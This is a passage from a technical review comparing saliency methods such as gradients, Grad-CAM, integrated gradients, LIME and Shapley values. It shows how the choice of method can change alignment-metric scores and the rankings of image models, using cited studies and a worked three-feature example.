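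Using the same method for every model did not solve the comparison problem either. Many of the 195 models were transformers, which divide a picture into patches and calculate how they relate to one another. With Vanilla Gradients, transformers scored lower than convolutional networks. Their maps also looked different, often consisting of rectangular blocks that line up with the patches. Bang and colleagues concluded that the scores of the two kinds of network are not directly comparable.

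They recommend using the same saliency method for every model in a comparison, so that a difference between methods is not mistaken for a difference between models. They also recommend a method that suits the model, which for transformers may mean one designed specifically for them. A developer choosing between a transformer and a convolutional network would have to ignore one of these recommendations.

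None of this shows whether the ranking of models changes with the saliency method. Two methods can produce very different ranges and still put the models in the same order, as in the example of the three models and the hospital. Bang and colleagues had scores from both methods for 150 models, enough to calculate a rank correlation, but neither the paper nor its appendix reports one. The correlation of 0.902 they report is between IoU and the pointing game, so it provides no evidence about the effect of changing the saliency method.

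A more recent study has the same limitation. In *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026) trained four networks to caption photographs and compared the networks' maps with the eye movements of 49 people. The networks that wrote captions with an LSTM, an older design, matched human gaze better than those that used a transformer. On one of the two captioning tasks, the LSTM networks reached 81% and 89% of the agreement that people had with one another, compared with 57% and 74% for the transformer networks. The LSTM networks also did better on five other alignment metrics.

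All these comparisons used only maps made from attention weights, which are numbers inside the network that set how much each patch contributes to the next word. Each transformer network produced 32 sets of these weights, and Christian and colleagues used the set that best matched human gaze. That choice favoured the transformers, so it cannot explain why they did worse. But a different kind of map, such as one made from gradients, might have ranked the four networks differently.

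### When the ranking changes

Morrison and colleagues tested rankings directly. They used two convolutional networks and two transformers as classifiers. Their saliency methods were Grad-CAM and XRAI, a gradient-based method that scores whole regions of a picture. The table gives the average IoUs.

| Network | Type | XRAI | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet B6 | Convolutional | 0.221 | 0.189 |
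| ResNet-101 | Convolutional | 0.197 | 0.216 |
| CaiT | Transformer | 0.082 | 0.101 |
| Swin | Transformer | 0.079 | 0.264 |

Swin moved from last with XRAI to first with Grad-CAM, while EfficientNet fell from first to third. Four of the six pairs of networks changed order. Some of the differences were too small to be reliable, but the difference between Swin and EfficientNet was statistically significant with both methods, in opposite directions. The pattern also held when Morrison and colleagues kept only the pictures for which all four networks predicted the same class. A developer who wanted the network most aligned with people would have chosen EfficientNet using XRAI and Swin using Grad-CAM.

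Morrison and colleagues write in their abstract that convolutional networks were more aligned under XRAI and transformers were more aligned under Grad-CAM. The figures do not quite support this reversal. Under Grad-CAM, the transformer CaiT came last, and the two convolutional networks still averaged slightly higher than the two transformers (0.203 against 0.183). The change came from Swin rather than from transformers in general.

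Morrison and colleagues call the work preliminary, and it covers only four networks and 100 pictures. Grad-CAM also requires a choice of layer. They used the last layer or block of each network and acknowledge that "last layer" can be ambiguous. Another choice might have changed the scores again, in which case naming the method would not be enough to specify how the scores were computed. Still, one clear counterexample is enough to show that a metric's ranking of models can depend on the saliency method.

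### Chest X-rays and the stability of maps

*Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026) reports a similar reversal with three networks trained to sort chest X-rays into five classes: normal, pneumonia, tuberculosis, COVID-19 and lung opacity. DenseNet201 reached 94% accuracy, and ResNet50V2 and InceptionV3 both reached 97%.

Elangovan and Ting used IoU to compare two maps of the same X-ray from the same network at different stages of training, rather than to compare maps with annotations. At the earlier stage, only the final layer had been trained on X-rays, and the rest of the network was unchanged from its training on ImageNet. At the later stage, the whole network had been fine-tuned on the X-rays. A high IoU meant that the map had changed little. A network could score perfectly by relying on the same irrelevant corner of the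 X-ray at both stages, and Elangovan and Ting make clear that they measured consistency rather than clinical correctness.

They used only the 2,430 X-rays that all three networks had classified correctly at both stages, so that corrected mistakes could not account for changes in the maps. They made the maps with two variants of Grad-CAM, LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++. Under LayerCAM, InceptionV3 was the most stable, with an IoU of 0.777 against 0.699 for DenseNet201. Under Grad-CAM++, DenseNet201 was the most stable, with 0.690 against 0.643 for InceptionV3. ResNet50V2 came last both times, with 0.519 and 0.383.

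The results for separate classes show where the reversal came from.

| Class | LayerCAM: DenseNet201 | LayerCAM: InceptionV3 | Grad-CAM++: DenseNet201 | Grad-CAM++: InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.833 | 0.806 | 0.816 | 0.622 |
| Pneumonia | 0.711 | 0.774 | 0.677 | 0.606 |
| Tuberculosis | 0.617 | 0.775 | 0.615 | 0.688 |
| COVID-19 | 0.825 | 0.720 | 0.818 | 0.404 |
| Lung opacity | 0.695 | 0.767 | 0.691 | 0.725 |
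| Weighted average | 0.699 | 0.777 | 0.690 | 0.643 |

The leading network changed between the two methods only for pneumonia, though the margins in the other four classes sometimes differed greatly. Elangovan and Ting gave rare classes extra weight in the average, and tuberculosis, with 4% of the test images, received 53% of the weight. Tuberculosis accounts for all of InceptionV3's lead under LayerCAM, since DenseNet201 leads slightly across the other four classes combined. In a paired comparison across the 2,430 images, InceptionV3 led by 0.019, which Elangovan and Ting classify as a negligible effect.

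It is therefore safer to say that the two networks were about equally stable under LayerCAM and that DenseNet201 was more stable under Grad-CAM++. The choice of method would have mattered to someone looking for the most stable network, but someone ruling out the least stable would have rejected ResNet50V2 either way. The method could also matter a great deal for a particular disease. InceptionV3's stability on COVID-19 fell from 0.720 to 0.404 with the change of method, while DenseNet201's hardly changed.

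Elangovan and Ting conclude that stability is a property of a model and a saliency method together. They compare claiming stability without naming the method to claiming statistical significance without naming the test. To the objection that a developer could choose the most suitable method and rely on that, they reply that there are no agreed criteria for matching methods to models. They largely accept a second objection, that methods disagree because they measure different things, but argue that this makes a general claim based on one method even harder to defend.

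The X-ray study is indirect evidence about alignment metrics, because nobody compared the maps with a radiologist's markings. It is also a narrow test of saliency methods, because LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ are both gradient-based and Elangovan and Ting applied them to the same layer of each network. The two methods differ mainly in how they combine the gradients. Less closely related methods would probably sometimes disagree, but Elangovan and Ting leave model-agnostic methods to future work.

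### A score that works with some methods and fails with others

A score can also lose its value altogether when the saliency method changes. Ristori, Bindini and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?*, set out to measure how realistic artificial pictures look. For each image generator, they trained a classifier to distinguish its pictures from real ones. They then combined the classifier's accuracy, a, with a measure of how strong its saliency maps were, s:

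SAS = a + a¹⁰⁰(1 − s)

Because accuracy is raised to the 100th power, the maps affect the score mainly when the classifier is almost perfect. The factor a¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37 at 99% accuracy but only about 0.006 at 95%. A high score means the pictures are easy to recognise as artificial.

This score involves no annotation, so it is not an alignment metric. Human judgments serve only as an outside check. Participants in an earlier benchmark had judged whether pictures were real, and the proportion of wrong answers gave a human error rate for each generator. If the score is good, it should fall as human error rises, and with integrated gradients it did. The correlations on four collections of pictures ranged from −0.69 to −0.96, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship, and all were statistically significant.

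Ristori and colleagues repeated the analysis with five other saliency methods. The relationship remained strong with SmoothGrad and GradientSHAP, which score individual pixels, but was generally not significant with Grad-CAM and two of its variants. A researcher who had started with Grad-CAM might have concluded that saliency maps were little use for judging realism. The results were consistent across only some of the methods, although Ristori and colleagues describe their framework as "stable and consistent across different saliency map methods". All six methods were gradient-based, so the experiment doesn't show whether the relationship would hold with a model-agnostic method.

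They attribute the failure to the low resolution of the Grad-CAM maps, typically only 7 by 7. These maps tended to highlight the same central area whichever generator had made the picture, while the useful evidence was in small flaws of texture and outline. The coarse methods seemed to work better on one collection, where the pictures were only 32 pixels wide.

The human error rates gave Ristori and colleagues a reason, independent of the maps' appearance, to prefer the finer maps. Morrison and colleagues had no comparable check. Their figures show that XRAI and Grad-CAM disagree about Swin, but not which method, if either, correctly identifies what Swin relies on.

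## How gradient-based and model-agnostic methods compute importance

Saliency methods define importance differently, so two of them can give conflicting results for a network such as Swin even when both are computed correctly. In the formulas below, f(x) is the model's score for one class on the input x, and xᵢ is the value of feature i.

### Plain gradient

Vanilla Gradients, or the plain gradient, measures the effect of a slight change in each feature by the size of the class score's derivative:

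|∂f(x)/∂xᵢ|

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a simple model whose score is a weighted sum of pixel values, so the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. Near a given image, a neural network's score is approximately such a sum, and the weights are the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixel values. For each pixel, they kept the largest absolute derivative among its three colour values. The whole map takes a single backward pass to compute, and the user has no settings to choose.

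Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found that taking the absolute values of the derivatives made saliency maps of ImageNet pictures clearer. They suggest that the sign of a derivative often depends on lighting and colour. For example, a white ball on a dark background and a dark ball on a light one have derivatives of opposite sign, even though they belong to the same class. The sign is more informative for handwritten digits, which are always white on black.

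The scattered dots in a plain gradient map are usually somewhat denser around the object. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that most of the scatter was meaningless, though the network may be using all these pixels. When they changed a picture imperceptibly, one pixel's derivatives changed a great deal, but the network's prediction stayed correct. They acknowledged that nobody can tell from a map alone whether its noise reflects how the network works.

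A few pixels in a gradient map have far larger derivatives than the others. Unless an analyst caps these extremes, the rest of the map can look almost black. The extremes can also distort an alignment metric, because they raise the map's mean and standard deviation. A cutoff based on those two figures then rises, and fewer pixels count as salient.

Saturation is a more serious weakness. Sarpong and Commey (2026) illustrate it in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of saliency methods, with the function f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). As x goes from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 0.993, nearly its maximum, but the curve flattens and its slope at x = 1 is only 0.034. The plain gradient therefore assigns very low importance to the one feature that produced the entire output. Similarly, if an image classifier has ample evidence for "dog", making the dog's face slightly fainter could hardly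 change the "dog" score, so the gradient would assign the face little importance.

Guided Backpropagation, which produced attractive outlines even from networks with random weights, modifies the plain gradient by discarding negative values at many points during the backward pass. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) point out that it can therefore miss features that count against a class, and that it still suffers from saturation.

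### SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad reduces the scatter by averaging. The user makes n copies of the input, adds different random noise to each, computes a gradient map for every copy and takes the average:

(1/n) Σₖ ∂f(x + εₖ)/∂xᵢ

Here εₖ is the noise added to copy k. Smilkov and colleagues got good results with noise whose standard deviation was 10–20% of the range of pixel values, though the best level varied from picture to picture. Using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. Averaging tends to cancel rapid fluctuations, leaving denser patches that often follow the object. In a random sample of 200 pictures, the maps were consistently more coherent than plain gradient maps, especially where the background was uniform. Smilkov and colleagues judged this by eye because they had no correct maps to compare with.

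A cleaner map may not be more faithful to the model. Sarpong and Commey show that the SmoothGrad average is the exact gradient of a different model, whose output for each input is the original model's average output over many noisy copies of that input. If the original model responds erratically to tiny changes, SmoothGrad hides this. Some versions take absolute values before averaging, so their result is not the gradient of any smoothed model.

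The noise SmoothGrad adds can push a pixel outside the range of real pictures, where the network's behaviour means little. This can happen to a white pixel, for example, because it already has the highest possible value. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes up to 12.62% of the remaining noise in SmoothGrad maps to such samples. Because the added noise is random, two runs on the same picture give slightly different maps.

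### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients deals with saturation by measuring derivatives along a whole path. The path starts from a baseline, x′, which is an input that stands for the absence of every feature. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, suggest a black image for pictures and a vector of zeros for text. The user moves from the baseline to the real input in small, equal steps, averages the derivatives at all the steps and multiplies each feature's average by the total change in that feature:

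IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

With a black baseline, the picture brightens as α goes from 0 to 1. As *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) explains, the plain gradient uses only the derivative at the end of this path, where α = 1. Integrated gradients also includes derivatives from earlier in the path, where the output was still rising. For the saturated curve above, it gives x a score of 0.993 instead of 0.034.

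Sundararajan and colleagues arrived at the method by writing down properties that any saliency method should have. They took this approach because every experiment they could think of failed to separate a faulty method from a faulty model or from the side effects of altering the data. One property is that if an input differs from the baseline in a single feature and the output also differs, that feature must have a non-zero score. The plain gradient can fail this test because of saturation. Integrated gradients satisfies a stronger condition, known as completeness:

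Σᵢ IGᵢ = f(x) − f(x′)

The scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline, a property called completeness. In practice, the user approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps and can check whether that is enough by seeing how closely the scores add up to this difference.

Integrated gradients maps tend to look sharper than plain gradient maps because the formula multiplies the derivatives by each feature's change from the baseline. Smilkov and colleagues warn that some of this sharpness may come from the input image itself. A strong edge between black and white can appear in the map even when the derivatives have no edge there.

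The same multiplication gives any feature equal to its baseline value a score of zero, so the choice of baseline matters. If the baseline is black and a classifier correctly recognises a black ball on a white background, the ball's pixels will still score zero. *Saliency Cards* (Boggust, Suresh and colleagues, 2022), a guide to choosing saliency methods, describes a medical example. Black pixels in an X-ray can indicate a fracture, but a software vendor who kept the usual black baseline would give doctors maps in which those pixels seemed unimportant.

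Other baselines include an average image, a blurred copy of the input, and a set of real images whose results the user averages, as in GradientSHAP. None is neutral. According to Sarpong and Commey, a zero baseline and an average baseline can give opposite signs to most features of the same input. They argue that this is not an error, because each baseline sets up a different comparison, but that researchers must report which one they used.

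The path can also pass through inputs unlike anything in the training data, such as very dark versions of a photograph, where the network's derivatives may be arbitrary. Researchers often raise this objection against model-agnostic methods, but it applies to integrated gradients too.

XRAI, one of the two methods that disagreed about Swin, usually builds on integrated gradients. It scores each region by the average score of its pixels. The map therefore depends on the integrated-gradients baseline and on how an algorithm divides the image into regions.

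### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM works on the grids of numbers inside a convolutional network. Each grid, or feature map, records where the network has detected a particular learned pattern. The method first gives every feature map a weight, which is the average derivative of the class score over the map's Z cells:

wₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂f/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

Aᵏᵢⱼ is the value of feature map k in row i and column j. The method then adds up the weighted feature maps and replaces negative totals with zero:

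Mᵢⱼ = max(0, Σₖ wₖAᵏᵢⱼ)

Suppose two feature maps have weights of 0.5 and −0.2. A cell with values of 4 and 1 scores 2 − 0.2 = 1.8. A cell with values of 1 and 5 scores 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, which is replaced with zero. Software then enlarges the grid to the size of the picture, which produces the smooth blobs typical of Grad-CAM.

*Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) explains that methods conventionally use the last convolutional layer because it should offer the best compromise between meaningful patterns and spatial detail. The spatial detail is still coarse. On an image 224 pixels wide, each cell of a 7-by-7 grid covers 32 by 32 pixels, or 1,024 in all. If the network correctly relied on a 10-by-10-pixel object, and the salient set was exactly the cell that contained it, the IoU would be only 100/1,024, or about 0.10. An analyst might blame the network for a low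 score caused by the size of the grid cells.

Averaging the derivatives over the grid also removes information about where each pattern mattered. If a pattern in one corner raised the class score and the same pattern elsewhere had no effect, Grad-CAM would still multiply both by the same weight. Sarpong and Commey report that the resulting map may not match what the network used, and that a variant called HiResCAM omits the averaging for this reason. Unlike integrated gradients, Grad-CAM does not require a baseline, but its scores do not add up to a change in output.

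### Occlusion

The simplest model-agnostic method is to cover part of the input and see what happens. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across photographs and recorded the network's probability for the correct class at each position. The score for a patch p is the drop in output when the square covers it:

f(x) − f(x with p covered)

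Occlusion tests whether a network recognises an object or only its surroundings by covering part of the image with a square and measuring how the output changes. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply reduced the probability of "pomeranian", and the network's most likely answer became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, one layer responded most strongly to lettering on the car, but the output depended most on a wheel. Occlusion can therefore distinguish what a network has detected from what its answer depends on.

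An occlusion map has soft blotches about the size of the square used to cover parts of the image. A large square blurs small details, while a small one may never cover enough of an object to change the output. Occlusion can also miss features that duplicate each other. If the classifier needs to see only one of a dog's ears, covering one ear at a time won't change the output, and both ears will seem unimportant. Shrikumar and colleagues group this problem with saturation and note that it affects perturbation methods as well as gradients.

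The covered image is also unnatural. Sundararajan and colleagues caution that a score may fall because the network has never seen anything like the altered image, rather than because the missing pixels mattered. Some researchers fill the gap with realistic content instead of grey, but they need a second model to generate it, and that model's mistakes can affect the map.

The amount of computation depends on how far the user moves the square at each step. A 32-pixel square that moves eight pixels at a time across a 224-pixel picture has 25 positions in each direction, so one map takes 625 runs of the model.

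### LIME

For a picture, LIME works in four steps:

1. An algorithm cuts the picture into pieces of similar pixels, known as superpixels.
2. LIME blanks out random combinations of pieces and records the model's output for each altered picture.
3. It gives each altered picture a weight, which is higher for pictures that are more like the original.
4. It fits a weighted sum that predicts the output from which pieces are visible.

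If zᵢ is 1 when piece i is visible and 0 when it is blank, the weighted sum for d pieces is

g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + w_d z_d

and LIME chooses the values of w that minimise

Σ π(z) × (f(x_z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

In this expression, x_z is the altered picture, π(z) is its weight and Ω(g) is a penalty that keeps the weighted sum simple. The scores are w₁ to w_d. In Shared Interest, Boggust and colleagues used 1,000 altered pictures for each photograph. Their maps show a few jigsaw-like pieces, and every pixel in a piece has the same score.

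The result therefore depends on how the algorithm divides the picture. Suppose a piece has 1,000 pixels, 400 on the object and the rest on the background. Even if the network uses only those 400, the whole piece enters the salient set, and its saliency coverage is 0.40. Smaller pieces could follow the object's outline more closely, but there would be more of them to test, and each would have less effect on its own. The number of pieces also matters when the analyst keeps a fixed number of them, as Boggust and colleagues did. Five pieces out of 20 usually cover much more of a picture than five out of 100.

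Sampling also introduces error. Fifty pieces have about a million billion possible combinations, so 1,000 samples cover a tiny fraction of them, and a second run can produce a different map. A radiologist interviewed for *Saliency Cards* worried about such variation because a diagnosis can depend on a small area of an image. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) write in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that, to their knowledge, implementations of LIME do not check the fitted sum on held-out samples. The scores may therefore partly reflect which samples happened to be drawn.

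LIME also has the problem of unnatural inputs, since a photograph with half its pieces missing is unlike anything in the training data. A weighted sum also cannot represent interactions, so when two pieces matter only together, it can only divide their joint effect between them.

### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the earnings of a team among its members. Applied to a model, the procedure starts with every feature absent and adds the features one at a time. Each feature's score is the change in output when it arrives, averaged over every possible order of arrival:

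φᵢ = Σ [|T|! (d − |T| − 1)! / d!] × [v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T)]

Here v(T) is the output when only the features in the group T are present, and the sum covers every group that does not include feature i. The factor in front is the fraction of all feature orderings in which the features before i are exactly those in T. As with integrated gradients, the scores add up to the difference between the output with all features present and the output with none.

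An exact calculation for d features needs 2^d outputs, which is already more than a million for 20 features. KernelSHAP makes an approximation possible by fitting the same type of weighted sum as LIME, with this weight for a combination in which m features are present:

π(z) = (d − 1) / [C(d, m) × m × (d − m)]

C(d, m) is the number of ways to choose m features from d. If the fit uses these weights and every possible combination, with no simplicity penalty, the fitted scores are exactly the Shapley values. The formula gives the most weight to combinations that are nearly empty or nearly full. With ten features, a combination with one feature present has 70 times the weight of a combination with five. In practice, KernelSHAP fits the sum to a random sample of combinations, so it has sampling error too. On superpixels, its map consists of solid pieces, like LIME's, and some can have negative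 scores.

Computing Shapley values requires deciding what it means for a feature to be absent. One option is to replace the feature with a value from a baseline or from other examples, regardless of the remaining features. This can create impossible inputs, such as a medical record for a six-year-old who has smoked for forty years. Another option is to use only values that are likely given the remaining features. This keeps the inputs realistic but can give credit to a feature that the model never uses.

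To see why, suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal and the model's output is x₁. Once we know x₂, we also know x₁ and therefore the output, so under the second option the Shapley calculation splits the credit equally between the two features, even though changing x₂ alone would not change the output. Under the first option, x₁ gets all the credit, but the calculation has to use inputs in which the two values differ, which never happens in the data. Sarpong and Commey describe a continuing disagreement among specialists over which option to use. For an alignment metric, crediting an unused feature seems the worse fault, because the metric is supposed to show what the model relied on.

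### Sufficient input subsets

Sufficient input subsets (SIS) finds a minimal subset of features that keeps the model's confidence in its original output at or above a user-set threshold when all other features are replaced with substitute values. SIS always gives the same result for a given input and settings, and that result can include several alternative subsets.

A minimal subset is easy to read but may omit a great deal. If one cue is enough, SIS does not add a second, even if the model would have used both. One developer of saliency methods interviewed for *Saliency Cards* preferred a less minimal map because they examined only a few inputs at a time and wanted to see every relevant feature, so as not to miss a misleading one.

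SIS also hides more of the input than most other methods. A review reduced to the word "beautiful" is very different from the reviews the model was trained on, so the model's confidence on it may be a poor guide to how it processes a full review. Raising the required confidence level can also add features to the subset.

### The time each method takes

An alignment metric needs a saliency map for every input, so small differences in speed between methods add up. *Saliency Cards* reports timings for one 224×224-pixel image, using a standard convolutional network and a single GPU. These timings are accurate only to the nearest power of ten.

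| Method | Family | Time per map |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Gradient-based | 0.01 seconds |
| Grad-CAM | Gradient-based | 0.01 seconds |
| Integrated gradients | Gradient-based | 0.1 seconds |
| RISE | Model-agnostic | 0.1 seconds |
| LIME | Model-agnostic | 10 seconds |
| KernelSHAP | Model-agnostic | 10 seconds |
| SIS | Model-agnostic | Too slow to be practical |

SmoothGrad takes about 20 times as long as the method it smooths. For a test set of 50,000 images, the plain gradient would take about eight minutes and LIME nearly six days. A faster version of SIS takes about 10 seconds per image, but it uses gradients, so it needs access to the model's internals.

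*Saliency Cards* concludes that none of the methods it surveyed was both model-agnostic and efficient. Its timings are slightly more favorable to RISE, which took about as long as integrated gradients. RISE averages many random masks, weighting each by the model's output for the masked image.

### One function, five methods

A small example shows how these definitions affect an alignment score. Consider a model with three features:

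f(x) = min(1, x₁ + x₂) + 0.2x₃

The first part comes from an example that Shrikumar and colleagues used to illustrate saturation. Features 1 and 2 could be a dog's two ears, either of which is enough for the classifier, and feature 3 could be a patch of grass that raises the score slightly. All three are present, so the input is (1, 1, 1) and the output is 1.2. The baseline is (0, 0, 0), and its output is 0.

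The **plain gradient** is 0 for features 1 and 2 and 0.2 for feature 3. At the input, x₁ + x₂ is 2, well above the limit of 1, so a slight change in either of the first two features has no effect.

**Occlusion.** Setting either feature 1 or feature 2 to zero leaves x₁ + x₂ at 1, and the output stays at 1.2. Setting feature 3 to zero lowers the output by 0.2, to 1.0.

**Integrated gradients** averages each feature's derivative along a path where all three features rise together from 0 to 1. In the first half of the path, x₁ + x₂ is below 1, and the derivative for each of the first two features is 1. In the second half, it is 0. Features 1 and 2 therefore get 0.5 each, and feature 3 gets 0.2.

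**Shapley values.** Whichever of features 1 and 2 is added first raises the output by 1, and the other adds nothing. Each comes before the other in half of the possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5. Feature 3 always adds 0.2, so its value is 0.2. KernelSHAP gives the same values if it uses all eight combinations of features.

**LIME.** This version weights all eight combinations equally and has no simplicity penalty. The score for a feature is then the average output when it is present minus the average output when it is absent. For feature 1, this is 1.1 − 0.6 = 0.5. Feature 2 also gets 0.5, and feature 3 gets 0.2.

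Suppose a person has marked the two ears, so the annotation G is {1, 2}, and an analyst defines the salient set S as every feature that scores above the map's average.

| Method | Family | Scores | Average | S | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Gradient-based | (0, 0, 0.2) | 0.07 | {3} | 0 |
| Occlusion | Model-agnostic | (0, 0, 0.2) | 0.07 | {3} | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | Gradient-based | (0.5, 0.5, 0.2) | 0.4 | {1, 2} | 1 |
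| Shapley values | Model-agnostic | (0.5, 0.5, 0.2) | 0.4 | {1, 2} | 1 |
| LIME, equal weights | Model-agnostic | (0.5, 0.5, 0.2) | 0.4 | {1, 2} | 1 |

The model, input, annotation and cutoff are the same in every row, but the score is either the lowest or the highest possible. If the prediction was correct, Shared Interest would label it "sufficient context" in the first two rows and "human aligned" in the others. Depending on the row, an analyst might conclude that the model relies on grass or that it uses exactly the features a person would.

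All five calculations are correct, and their results differ according to which features each method changes together, not whether it is gradient-based or model-agnostic. The plain gradient and occlusion both change one feature while leaving the others in place, and in this model changing a single ear that way does not affect the output. The other three methods measure the effect of removing or reducing several features together, and they give each ear a share of their joint effect. This fits Han and colleagues' finding that many saliency methods approximate the model in the same general way but over different sets of altered inputs.

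A method's settings can affect the scores as much as the choice of method. If the baseline for integrated gradients is (1, 0, 0), one ear is present from the start, so x₁ + x₂ never falls below 1 and the scores become (0, 0, 0.2). LIME gives the same scores if almost all the weight goes to the complete input and the three combinations with one feature missing, because occlusion uses those same inputs. Occlusion finds the ears if the patch is large enough to cover both, since the output then drops by 1.

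SmoothGrad stays close to the plain gradient. With noise of 20%, x₁ + x₂ falls below 1 in only about 1 of every 5,000 noisy copies, so each ear gets an average score of roughly 0.0002. SIS gives a result between the two groups. If the required output is 1, either ear alone is enough, and a subset with one ear has an IoU of 0.5. If the required output is 1.1, the subset must also include the grass, and the IoU falls to a third.

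The last three methods in the table agree partly because of the function chosen. With three interchangeable features instead of two, as in min(1, x₁ + x₂ + x₃), integrated gradients and Shapley values would give each feature a third, but LIME with equal weights would give each a quarter. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a sharper disagreement for the function min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3) with a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because it is the smaller value all along the path and so sets the output. Shapley values divide the credit equally, because the output stays at zero until both features are present. Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented integrated gradients, concede that preferring either answer seems somewhat subjective.

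## Why saliency methods disagree, and whether one family is the better proxy

Han and colleagues prove that eight common methods all fit a simple function to the model near the input and differ only in which altered inputs they use and how they measure the fit. They use this result to explain disagreements like those in the three-feature example.

Six of the eight are the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, occlusion, LIME and KernelSHAP. The other two are gradient × input, which multiplies each feature's derivative by the feature's value, and C-LIME, a version of LIME that adds random noise to features instead of blanking them.

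### One procedure behind eight methods

The simple function, g, is a weighted sum of the features, and its weights are the saliency scores. To find it, the analyst alters the input x at random many times and picks the g that best matches the model on average:

g* = argmin E[ℓ(f, g, x, ξ)]

Here ξ is the random alteration, E is the average over all alterations, and ℓ is the loss, which measures the mismatch between f and g. The altered inputs make up the neighbourhood. Two losses cover all eight methods. Squared error compares the outputs of f and g, and gradient matching compares their derivatives.

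| Method | Neighbourhood | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | The input plus vanishingly small noise | Gradient matching |
| SmoothGrad | The input plus larger noise | Gradient matching |
| C-LIME | The input plus larger noise | Squared error |
| Integrated gradients | The whole input scaled by a number from 0 to 1 | Gradient matching |
| Gradient × input | The whole input scaled by a number just below 1 | Gradient matching |
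| LIME | Random features blanked, with more weight near the input | Squared error |
| KernelSHAP | Random features blanked, with Shapley weights | Squared error |
| Occlusion | One feature singled out at a time | Squared error |

The loss mostly matches the division into families, but the neighbourhood doesn't. C-LIME is model-agnostic and SmoothGrad is gradient-based, yet they share a neighbourhood, and Han and colleagues cite an earlier proof that they produce the same scores on average. Han and colleagues also computed saliency maps on 100 test cases for a neural network that predicts life expectancy from national statistics. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad gave similar scores, while integrated gradients and gradient × input gave scores closer to those of LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion.

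The linear model f(x) = 3x₁ + 0.5x₂, evaluated at (0.1, 2), shows why the methods disagree. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME return the weights, (3, 0.5), which measure sensitivity, or how fast the output changes with each feature. The other five methods, using zero to represent an absent feature, return each weight times the feature's value, (0.3, 1), which measures contribution, or how much of the output each feature supplies. Feature 1 ranks first by sensitivity and second by contribution, even though the model is simple and no method makes an approximation error.

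Han and colleagues prefer the first result. Their guiding principle is that a method should recover the model exactly if the model is itself a weighted sum. For continuous data, they therefore recommend the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, C-LIME, or integrated gradients without the final multiplication by the input. For features that are either present or absent, they recommend LIME, KernelSHAP or occlusion.

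This principle suits someone who wants to learn the model's general rule, but it is less suitable for an alignment metric, which scores one output at a time. If x₁ were 0, its sensitivity would still be 3, so it would still rank as the most important feature even though it added nothing to the output.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Most models are not weighted sums, so g can't match them everywhere. Han and colleagues measure the unavoidable error as

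d(f, G) = min over g in G of the maximum loss over all inputs

where G is the set of simple functions allowed. In words, d is the worst error that remains even for the g whose worst error is smallest. Their theorem starts with any explanation whose loss stays below some small amount throughout one neighbourhood. There is always another neighbourhood in which the same explanation has a loss of at least d.

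The saturated curve f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) illustrates this. At x = 1 the slope is 0.034, and the tangent line there fits the curve closely near that point. Extended back to x = 0, it predicts an output of 0.96 instead of the true 0. A line from the baseline at x = 0 to the input at x = 1 matches the curve at both ends, as integrated gradients requires, but is about 30 times too steep at x = 1. Each line describes the model well over the range it was chosen for.

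The theorem rules out a method that is best for every neighbourhood, so an analyst choosing a proxy has to decide first which alterations matter. Some methods can still be better than others for a given purpose. Once the analyst has fixed the neighbourhood and the loss, the best explanation is the one that minimises the average loss there. The theorem also doesn't constrain a truly linear model, for which d is zero.

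The same problem affects tests of faithfulness, where the choice of test can determine which methods do best. Han and colleagues altered the features that each method ranked lowest and measured how much the output changed, since altering unimportant features should make little difference. When they replaced the features with zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient × input did best. When they added random noise instead, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad did best.

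This account doesn't cover Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation, or Grad-CAM++, which is one of the two methods in the chest X-ray reversal. The theorem therefore can't explain some of the disagreements in the literature, including ones that have changed model rankings.

### How often methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) began *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* by asking 25 data scientists what they would count as a disagreement. All used saliency methods at work, and 22 almost always applied more than one to the same prediction. Twenty-one had often seen the methods conflict. The group judged disagreement by which features ranked highest, their order and the signs of their scores. Almost nobody compared the sizes of the scores, because 24 of the 25 thought that different methods scored features on different scales.

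Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Feature agreement, for example, is the share of the top k features that two maps have in common, and rank agreement also requires each shared feature to hold the same position. They then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods on models for tabular data, text and photographs. For methods that rely on sampling, they used enough samples that adding more made little difference, so chance variation explains little of their results.

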